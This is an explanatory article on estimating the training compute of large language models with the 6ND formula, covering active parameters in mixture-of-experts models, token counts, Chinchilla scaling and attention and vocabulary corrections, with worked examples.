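# Estimating the training compute of large language models and the relative size of reinforcement-learning post-training

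## Compute, parameters, tokens and the stages of training

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. For a large language model, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed during training. The rule dates from 2020, when nearly all the arithmetic went into one long stage in which the model learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Published estimates of how much compute reinforcement learning adds differ by large factors, partly because its compute has to be counted differently from that of the first stage.

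### Operations and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The two are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for both. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares days of chip time to days of travel. The distance covered in a day depends on whether one walks or drives, and the number of operations performed, which is the quantity to be estimated, likewise depends on the speed of the chip.

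Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, has a peak speed of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format, or about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Real workloads run well below the peak, so converting chip time into operations also requires a figure for utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that its developers spent 6,144.6 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour) producing a synthetic text corpus. They had not tracked utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20%, which gives about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 40% would have doubled the estimate. For comparison, the paper cites 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for training Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta.

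Compute figures can be misread because sources use different units and count operations differently. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Some measuring software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip executes the pair as one instruction. Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip specifications usually do, and mixing these two counting methods produces an error of exactly a factor of two.

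### Parameters, tokens and passes

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A tiny layer that connects three inputs to two outputs has six, one for each connection (plus two offsets, which are negligible in a large layer). To process one set of inputs, the layer multiplies along each connection and adds up the results, which takes about twelve operations, or two per parameter. This ratio also holds at realistic sizes. Epoch AI gives the example of a block that expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrinks them back to 1,024. It has about 8.4 million parameters and needs about 17 million FLOP per token.

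A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are not used for that token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest has about 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, but only 23.6 billion of them process each token. N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, because using the total would overstate the compute about sixteenfold.

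Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, or punctuation marks. In one early corpus of web pages, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per word. This ratio depends on the vocabulary, the set of different tokens available to the model. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the others in the family have about 250,000, so the same document is split into more tokens for the smallest model. D is the number of tokens processed in training, so a text used three times counts three times.

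Training on those tokens alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". In the forward pass, the model takes the first five words and computes a probability for every possible next token, giving "Paris", say, 30%. The backward pass then works from the error in that prediction back through the layers, computing how each parameter should change to make "Paris" more likely. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which is why the formula has a factor of six rather than two. Generating text requires only forward passes, which matters for reinforcement learning because a good part of the work there is generation.

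### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining, the first stage, repeats the task just described over a very large corpus. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the sequence of further stages that became standard. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and hired about 40 people to write and judge answers.

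Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. People wrote good replies to prompts, such as a request for five ideas for recovering one's enthusiasm at work, and the model learned to predict those replies token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and there is much less of it, about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning (RL) followed. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, people ranked them, and a second model learned from the rankings to score any answer. The main model then generated new answers, known as rollouts, and each update made high-scoring ones more likely, without anyone having to write the right answer in advance.

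The stages after pretraining added little compute. Ouyang and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL at 60, compared with 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. That gives an RL ratio (RL compute divided by pretraining compute) of about 1.6%.

The order of the training stages is less fixed now. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then ran a "mid-training" stage on another 1.9 trillion, with the same next-token objective but more carefully chosen text and much longer documents. Next they trained five separate specialists, for search, tool use and other domains, using RL in which the model acts in an environment and a verifier scores the outcome. They then merged the five into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of the 2022 order. The fine-tuning alone used about 330 billion tokens, slightly more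 than all of GPT-3's pretraining. Because the amount and kind of work in "post-training" (everything after pretraining) vary so much, a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing which stages it includes.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

Many developers do not publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its questions and its list of companies between those editions, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but individual cases also suggest that disclosure has declined. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for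 its Llama 4 flagship, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Forecasters want estimates of training compute because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and growth in compute is easier to project than growth in ability. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) covers more than two thousand models, of which the first with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers also have a reason to calculate training compute, because some laws use it as a threshold for legal duties. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, adds up the operations in each stage of training to classify its model under the EU's AI Act.

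An outsider can estimate training compute by counting operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, as 6ND does, or by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the inputs are available, because utilisation is hard to guess from outside. For a handful of models where both methods were possible, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. This is reassuring about the methods, but less so about estimates for models whose inputs are themselves guesses. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects it to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and "speculative" if the margin is a factor of 30 in either direction.

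### Where the rule came from, and the 20-to-1 ratio

The formula first appeared in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) as a quick way to estimate the compute used in each training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to see how prediction error falls as models, datasets and compute budgets grow, and they needed the estimate to plot error against compute. They counted about 2N operations per token for the forward pass and twice that for the backward pass, leaving out some smaller terms. Multiplying the total, 6N, by the number of tokens, D, gives 6ND.

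"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that most of a larger compute budget should go into a bigger model. In its fits, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger and nearly twice as much text. Larger models were attractive partly because they need fewer tokens to reach a given error. Developers followed this advice and trained GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each, despite their very different sizes.

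Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 training runs. They looked for the N and D that minimise the prediction error L(N, D) at a fixed compute C. Under the counting rule 6ND = C, choosing the model size N also sets the amount of data, D = C/(6N). In one of their three approaches, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The error had a clear minimum at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not make use of all their text and larger models saw too little. Across budgets, the best N and the best D grew at nearly the same rate, each roughly as the square root of C.

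If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the ratio between them stays constant. This is the origin of the "20 tokens per parameter" figure that people still quote. The ratios below follow from the optimal token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list for each approach.

| Model size | Tokens per parameter, lowest point of training curves | Tokens per parameter, fixed budgets | Tokens per parameter, fitted formula |
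|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The first two approaches support the slogan fairly well. The third fits one formula for the error to all the runs, and it does not support the slogan because its recommended ratio climbs steadily with size. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals for that fit. As a practical test, the DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla clearly did better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

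The 6ND formula and the 20-to-1 ratio are different kinds of result, though people often cite them together as "the Chinchilla scaling laws". Anyone can check 6ND without training a model, by listing the model's operations and adding them up. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. The ratio is an empirical finding about which models turn out best for a given compute budget, and only training runs can establish it. 6ND would still count the operations correctly if the ratio were 5-to-1 or 100-to-1.

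The disagreement between the two teams illustrates this, since both used the same rule but gave very different advice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then removed the causes of the difference one at a time. Its initial fit put the ideal model for Chinchilla's compute budget at about 3 trillion parameters. Counting the compute of the model's final layer, which the 2020 work had left out, reduced this to 787 billion. A shorter warm-up (the opening phase, in which the size of the updates gradually rises) reduced it to 292 billion, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size reduced it to 77 billion, close to the real Chinchilla. The warm-up and the optimiser settings concern how the models were trained, but the final layer is a matter of counting, so the separation is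 not perfect. A careless choice of what to include in N can distort the advice as well as the total, especially in small experiments, where the final layer is a large part of the model.

EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, pointed out in its 2023 guide *Transformer Math 101* that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for someone who wants the best performance for the least training compute. The ratio ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The group advised choosing an acceptable running cost first and then training on as many tokens as possible. Developers have since gone far in that direction. The 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, for example, was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, or about 3,200 per parameter. The same counting rule gives about 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP for its training, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla,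 which has ten times as many parameters.

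## Where the factor of six comes from and how to apply it

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. Most of a model's parameters are weights, numbers that multiply an input, and a matrix multiplication takes the same number of operations for each weight. Counting the operations for a single weight is therefore enough to derive the rule.

### One weight, six operations

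In a layer with several inputs and outputs, a weight w connects input x to output y. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies w by x and adds the product to the running sum for y. These two operations total 2 FLOP per token.

The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. By the time it reaches this layer, the chip has already computed g, the rate at which the model's prediction error would change if the output y changed slightly. The chip multiplies g by x and adds the product to a total over all the tokens in the batch (the text processed between two updates), which gives how the error depends on the weight w. It also multiplies g by w and adds that product to a total over all the outputs that x feeds, which gives how the error depends on the input x. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP, and the forward and backward passes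 together take 6.

Training needs the calculation for the input because x is the output of the previous layer, which uses the total for x as its own g. This calculation doesn't change the current layer's weights.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same derivation for a whole matrix. Let X hold T tokens with p numbers each, W be a p × m matrix of weights, and G hold the values of g for every token and output. Multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes about 2abc operations, since each of the ac entries in the result is a sum of b products.

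| Step | Product | Shapes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | XW | (T × p)(p × m) | 2Tpm |
| Gradient for the weights | XᵀG | (p × T)(T × m) | 2Tpm |
| Gradient for the inputs | GWᵀ | (T × m)(m × p) | 2Tpm |

The total is 6Tpm. The matrix has pm weights, so the cost is again six operations per weight per token.

A network's first layer can need less compute in the backward pass, because no earlier layer needs a gradient from it. Epoch AI checked this on small networks with an Nvidia tool that counts operations. The backward pass took about as much compute as the forward pass when nearly all the weights were in the first layer and the batches were large, and about twice as much when nearly all the weights were in later layers. The tool miscounts some operations, so these measurements only roughly confirm the saving. Language models do not get this saving, because they begin by looking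 up each token's list of learned numbers in a table, and the first matrix has to pass a gradient back to that table.

### From one matrix to a whole model

Most large language models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same few kinds of matrices. In a common design, each layer has a feed-forward block with three matrices of d × f weights and an attention block with four matrices of d × d. The attention block lets a token draw on earlier ones. Here d is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and f is the inner width of the feed-forward block. Training on T tokens takes 18Tdf floating-point operations for the feed-forward block and 24Td² for the attention matrices. The total is 6T(3df + 4d²), where 3df + 4d² is the number of weights in the layer. Adding up the layers gives 6ND, where N is the number of weights in all the layers and D is the number of training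 tokens, written as T above.

Attention also compares tokens with each other, which uses no weights, so the formula leaves it out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, omitted this computation on the grounds that it was typically under 10% of total compute.

### Biases, normalisation and the optimiser

Some layers add a constant, called a bias, to each output. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights and 4,096 biases, so adding the biases accounts for roughly one in 2,000 of the operations in its forward pass.

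Normalisation, which rescales the numbers representing a token, also takes little compute. The largest *K2-Horizon* model uses 6,144 numbers per token. Squaring each one, adding the squares and dividing each number by a common factor takes about 18,000 operations. Multiplying the same numbers by one of the attention matrices, which is 6,144 × 6,144, takes about 75 million. The gap is larger in wider models, because the operations for normalisation grow in proportion to the width, while those for the matrix grow with the square of the width.

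The optimiser, which turns gradients into new parameter values, runs once per batch, not once per token. Epoch AI counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the simplest optimiser and about 18 for Adam, a very common one. The K2 team used AdamW, a close variant of Adam, with batches of 33.6 million tokens. At 18 FLOP per parameter, updating all 379 billion parameters takes about 6.8 × 10^12 FLOP, compared with 4.7 × 10^18 for the forward and backward passes on the same batch. All 450,000 updates in pretraining take about 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP in total, less than the passes for a single batch.

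Software that counts operations directly often omits similar things. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, measures training FLOP per token from the operations a model executes. Its count includes matrix and attention operations but leaves out optimiser updates and normalisation.

Recomputation adds a larger amount of work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing all of them would take about 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. Developers therefore discard many of the results and compute them again. EleutherAI puts the extra work at no more than one additional forward pass, which would raise the operations the chips perform from 6ND to at most 8ND. Training compute figures conventionally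 exclude this work because it depends on how much memory the developer had, not on the model.

### What counts as N

N is the number of parameters used to process one token. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) defines N carefully because it compares designs in which N differs from the number of stored parameters. For mixture-of-experts layers, it counts only the parameters of the experts selected for the token. For looped models, which send a token through the same layers several times, it counts a layer's parameters again on each pass. A looped model with 1 billion stored parameters, all used twice per token, would have an N of 2 billion.

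The GPT-3 paper had already made an adjustment of this kind for T5, a Google model built in two halves. Each token passes through only one half, so training T5 takes 3 FLOP per stored parameter per token, not 6.

If a developer publishes a model's dimensions but not its parameter count, adding up the weights in its matrices gives N. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, does this for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The feed-forward blocks contain 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 weights in each of 80 layers, or about 56 billion. Attention adds 12 billion and the vocabulary tables about 2 billion, for a total of about 70 billion. Authors differ on whether to include the vocabulary tables, but in a model this large the choice changes the result by only a few percent.

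For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes the parameters outside the experts as well as those in the experts each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI calculated from its published configuration that 653 billion of these belong to experts that each process only some tokens. Each token uses 8 of the 256 such experts in a layer, or about 20 billion parameters in total. The other 18 billion parameters, including the attention layers, process nearly every token. This brings N to about 38 billion, close to the 37 billion that DeepSeek reports. Multiplying all 671 billion by 8/256 would have given only 21 billion.

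This shortcut may explain an early error about Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 of 896 experts active. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before Moonshot released the weights, estimated 50 billion active parameters, which is exactly 2.8 trillion × 16/896. The figure in Moonshot's technical report is 104 billion, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, so a compute estimate based on the earlier figure would be about half as large as it should be.

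Even a developer's own parameter count can need checking before it goes into the formula. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the model's activated parameters as "8B/16B" in a comparison table, so the reader has to establish which number applies to training.

### What counts as D

D is the number of tokens processed, which is the batch size in tokens multiplied by the number of training steps. Kaplan and colleagues originally wrote the rule as 6NBS, where B is the batch size and S is the number of steps. This version is useful when a developer publishes training settings but no token count. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 33,554,432 tokens per batch × 450,000 steps gives 15.1 trillion tokens.

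*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for repeated text by writing the rule as C ≈ 6 × N × U × (1 + R), where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of times they are repeated after the first pass. A corpus of 1 trillion unique tokens used four times has R = 3 and D = 4 trillion.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts fine-tuning tokens in the same way, over all epochs (complete passes through the data), and pads or cuts every example to a fixed length. If the model processes the padding, that uses compute too, so a count of only the meaningful tokens would be too low.

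D also depends on which stages an estimate covers. Including mid-training raises the total for the largest K2-Horizon model by about 13%. Other developers may report one combined number for pretraining and mid-training.

### Three worked estimates

The units help to avoid mistakes. Six is a number of FLOP per parameter per token, so multiplying it by parameters and by tokens leaves FLOP. For GPT-3:

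6 FLOP per parameter per token × 175 × 10^9 parameters × 300 × 10^9 tokens = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 for the same model. An exact parameter count slightly under 175 billion would explain the 0.3% difference. Dividing the estimate of 3.15 × 10^23 by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, close to the 3,640 that OpenAI reported.

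For Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 FLOP per parameter per token × 405 × 10^9 parameters × 15.6 × 10^12 tokens = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The agreement shows that the inputs are right, but it is weak evidence for the rule itself, since Meta may well have used the same formula. The paper also gives the corpus size as "about 15T" tokens, which would have made the estimate 4% lower.

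*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 FLOP per parameter per token × 49 × 10^9 active parameters × 33 × 10^12 tokens = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore needed about a quarter of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, although it has four times as many parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens.

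### Using total parameters by mistake

The most common error with mixture-of-experts models is to use the total parameter count instead of the active count. For DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens × 6 gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and more than DeepSeek's chips could have done in the reported time, even at peak speed. It would also place DeepSeek-V3 well above Llama 3.1 405B, which actually used more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

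The next table repeats the comparison for several models, including Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. The figures for Trinity Large come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute, active parameters (FLOP) | Compute, total parameters (FLOP) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
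| K2-Horizon, largest | 23.6 billion | 376 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 16 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 22 times |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 31 times |
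| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 33 times |

(The K2-Horizon counts leave out the vocabulary tables.) The size of the error varies from model to model, so no standard factor can correct it afterwards. Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have the same number of active parameters, but Trinity Large needed about half the compute because it processed about half the tokens. Its larger total parameter count did not affect the compute. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the mistaken figure is above 10^26 FLOP, a level very few models had reached by 2025, and the correct figure is about a tenth of that.

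### How errors carry through

Because the formula is a product, an error in N or D produces a proportional error in C. If N is 10% too high, so is C, and if D is also 10% too high, C is 21% too high. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists Chinchilla with 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind reported gives 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 4% higher entirely because D is larger.

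Larger uncertainties multiply in the same way. If N and D are each known only to within a factor of 2, C could be off by as much as a factor of 4. Independent errors often partly cancel, however, and if they are also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. This is just within the factor of 3 that *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, allows for a "confident" estimate.

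The same proportionality makes the rule a quick check on published numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues list 20 billion tokens and 1.20 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters, which matches 6ND exactly. For a 175-billion-parameter model, one of their projections lists 12.0 trillion tokens and 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, but the rule gives 1.26 × 10^25. The exponent is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed figure is also lower than the one for a 67-billion-parameter model trained on a third as many tokens.

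An error in N largely cancels when comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning on the same model, because N multiplies the compute of both stages. Errors in the token counts do not cancel, because each stage has its own count, and developers publish the reinforcement learning count much less often.

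## What the formula omits inside the model

The formula 6ND covers only operations that involve a parameter. It leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. It can also miscount the compute for the vocabulary tables, because not all of their parameters need arithmetic. Both errors are largest in small models. For a large model that trains on passages of a few thousand tokens, they usually come to less than 10%.

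### Attention and the length of the text

In a standard transformer layer of width h, a list of h numbers represents each token. The attention block has four h × h matrices, or 4h² weights. The feed-forward block has another 8h² weights in the older design, which uses two matrices. The forward pass through these 12h² weights takes 24h² FLOP per token, or 24sh² for a sequence of s tokens.

Attention then relates the tokens to each other. For each pair of tokens, the chip multiplies two lists of numbers together to get a score for how relevant one token is to the other. It then adds up information from all the tokens, weighted by these scores. Each of the two steps takes about 2h FLOP per pair, and a sequence of s tokens has s² pairs, so the forward pass for one layer takes

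24sh² + 4s²h FLOP

The comparisons therefore increase the count for the weights by a fraction 4s²h / 24sh² = s/(6h). The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass for both terms, so the fraction is the same for training as a whole. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) includes the same s/(6h) term.

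A model that predicts the next token can use only earlier tokens, so it ignores about half of the token pairs. Some software computes scores for these pairs and then masks them. Software that skips them does half the work, which lowers the added fraction to about s/(12h).

| Width h | Sequence length s | Added by attention, all pairs | Added by attention, masked pairs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
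| 16,384 | 131,072 | 133% | 67% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 33% | 17% |

The first width is that of Llama 3.1 405B and the second is that of Llama 3 8B. If the software skips masked pairs, the error in 6ND reaches 10% when the sequence length is about 1.2 times the model's width, or roughly 20,000 tokens for the 405B model and 5,000 for the 8B model. At twelve times the width, the comparisons take as much compute as all the weights in the layers. Developers often use very long sequences only in a short final stage of training, so the error over a whole run is usually much smaller than the 67% in the table.

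Many recent models have three feed-forward matrices instead of two. If the inner width stays at 4h, each layer has 16h² weights, and How To Scale Your Model gives the added fraction as s/(8h) when all token pairs are counted. By that estimate, attention dominates only beyond about 64,000 tokens in a model about 8,000 wide. Some developers narrow the inner width to compensate for the third matrix. Llama 2 7B, for example, has an inner width of about 2.7h, which returns the layer to about 12h² weights and the fraction to s/(6h).

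Porian and colleagues use a version of the correction that does not depend on the feed-forward design. They count attention as extra parameters and add these to N. When the software skips masked pairs, the extra parameters equal the number of layers × the context length s × the width h. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, a context of 4,096 tokens and a width of 8,192, so attention adds the equivalent of 2.7 billion parameters, or about 4% of N.

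Published corrections can differ by a factor of two because some include masked token pairs. *MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training large models on a single chip, includes them in its formula, 6ND + 12LHT², where L is the number of layers, H the width and T the sequence length. On that count, its reported speeds and times imply about 14 times as many operations per token for sequences of 512,000 tokens as for sequences of 1,000.

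At a fixed sequence length, attention's comparisons between tokens take a larger share of compute in small models because they are narrower. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives exact counts for sequences of 2,048 tokens, excluding masked pairs. The comparisons make up 16.8% of training compute for a model with 19 million parameters, but only 5.4% for one with 2.1 billion. Omitting them is a problem for scaling research, which fits trends to small models and extends them to large ones, because an error that changes with model size alters the slope of the trend.

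### The vocabulary tables

A language model's input table holds h numbers for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The model only looks up the right row, which takes no arithmetic. At the output, the model multiplies its final list of numbers by a table of the same size to score every possible next token. *NITP* (2026) counts 0 FLOP for the lookup and about 6Vh FLOP per training token for the output, which matches the usual rule of six operations per parameter. For counting compute, N should therefore include the output table but not the input table. Some models use one table for both purposes, and N should then include it once.

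In large models the choice hardly matters. The tables grow in proportion to the model's width, while the weights in the layers grow roughly with the cube of the width, because larger models are both wider and deeper. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models, which had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. In that fit, the table is as large as the rest of the model when the rest has about 10 million parameters. It is about 22% as large as the rest at 100 million parameters, 5% at 1 billion and 0.2% at 100 billion.

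Vocabularies have grown since then. Most of the K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, for which the same relationship would put the even split at about 230 million parameters. The vocabulary can therefore matter in larger models than before.

*ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written by AI agents, replaces 6ND with a separate count for each type of operation. Applying its formulas to the dimensions of two MiniCPM4 models, at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, gives the following breakdown.

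| Share of training compute | MiniCPM4 0.5B | MiniCPM4 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers | 67% | 90% |
| Comparisons between tokens | 19% | 6% |
| Output table | 14% | 4% |

If N covered only the layers, 6ND would underestimate the smaller model's compute by a third and the larger model's by 10%. Including the output table in N would reduce these shortfalls to 19% and 6%, respectively.

### The last layer and the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

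The output table is also the final layer that Kaplan and colleagues left out, which explains part of their disagreement with the Chinchilla team. Porian and colleagues calculated the share of parameters this omits for each of their 16 models. It is 8% for the largest model (902 million parameters) and 94% for the smallest (5 million).

On a plot of the best model size against compute, leaving out the last layer moves the points down much further for small budgets than for large ones. This makes the line through them steeper, which overstates how fast model size should grow with compute. When Porian and colleagues included the last layer, the exponent relating model size to compute fell from 0.835 to 0.706 on one dataset and from 0.864 to 0.699 on another. The Chinchilla exponent is about 0.5, so the last layer accounts for roughly 40% of the gap.

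Porian and colleagues also repeated the analysis with attention's comparisons included. Their final exponent barely changed, from 0.497 to 0.505, because the comparisons add a similar percentage of compute, between 10% and 21%, to every model in their range. The extrapolated best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget changed more, rising from 77 to 94 billion parameters.

Pearce and Song give a larger role to how parameters are counted. They started from the Chinchilla formula for prediction error, left the vocabulary tables out of the parameter counts, and fitted a new trend over the small model sizes that Kaplan's team had used. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the tables.

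This shows that the counting method alone can produce a gap of the right size. It is weaker evidence that the counting method produced all of the actual gap, because the vocabulary makes up most of the parameters in models this small. Porian and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They did more than 900 training runs, with models of up to 902 million parameters, and corrected the differences between the two studies one at a time.

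The Chinchilla parameter counts are also in some doubt. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated them from the published dimensions of 50 models. None of the printed counts matched the standard formula. They differed from it by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer, instead of four, matched 44 of the 50 counts.

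The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever of these counts was used. Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately introduced larger errors. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Including or excluding a vocabulary table has a similar effect, since the table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

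### How close 6ND comes to a full count

The Chinchilla paper compared a fuller count of training compute with 6ND for six models. The fuller count was 1.03 times 6ND for the smallest model (73 million parameters) and 1.10 times for the next (305 million). The ratio then fell as the models got larger, through 1.08, 1.04 and 1.03, to 0.99 for the largest (6.8 billion).

The figure for the smallest model looks too low. Adding up the operations listed in the paper gives a ratio of at least 1.23, even without attention's comparisons. This is partly because the list counts the input lookup as a multiplication. For the largest model, the same list gives about 1.03, including the comparisons. The table is therefore better evidence for models with billions of parameters than for very small ones.

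*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) makes the same comparison for Meta's Llama 2 models at 4,096 tokens. The ratios were 1.12 for the 7B model, 1.13 for the 13B and 1.20 for the 70B. This rise with size is surprising, because attention should add a smaller fraction in a wider model.

The reason is a design called grouped-query attention. An attention block is divided into heads that make separate comparisons. Each head uses a query (the list of numbers for the current token) and keys and values (the lists for the earlier tokens). In Llama 2 70B, eight heads share each set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices, are an eighth of the usual size. Yin and Rush's formula counts all four as full size, which gives about 78 billion parameters instead of 69 billion. This accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points by which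 their count exceeds 6ND.

The last two columns below use the actual parameter counts, both for N and for the fuller count.

| Model | Actual parameters | Published ratio | Corrected ratio, all pairs | Corrected ratio, masked pairs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0 billion | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

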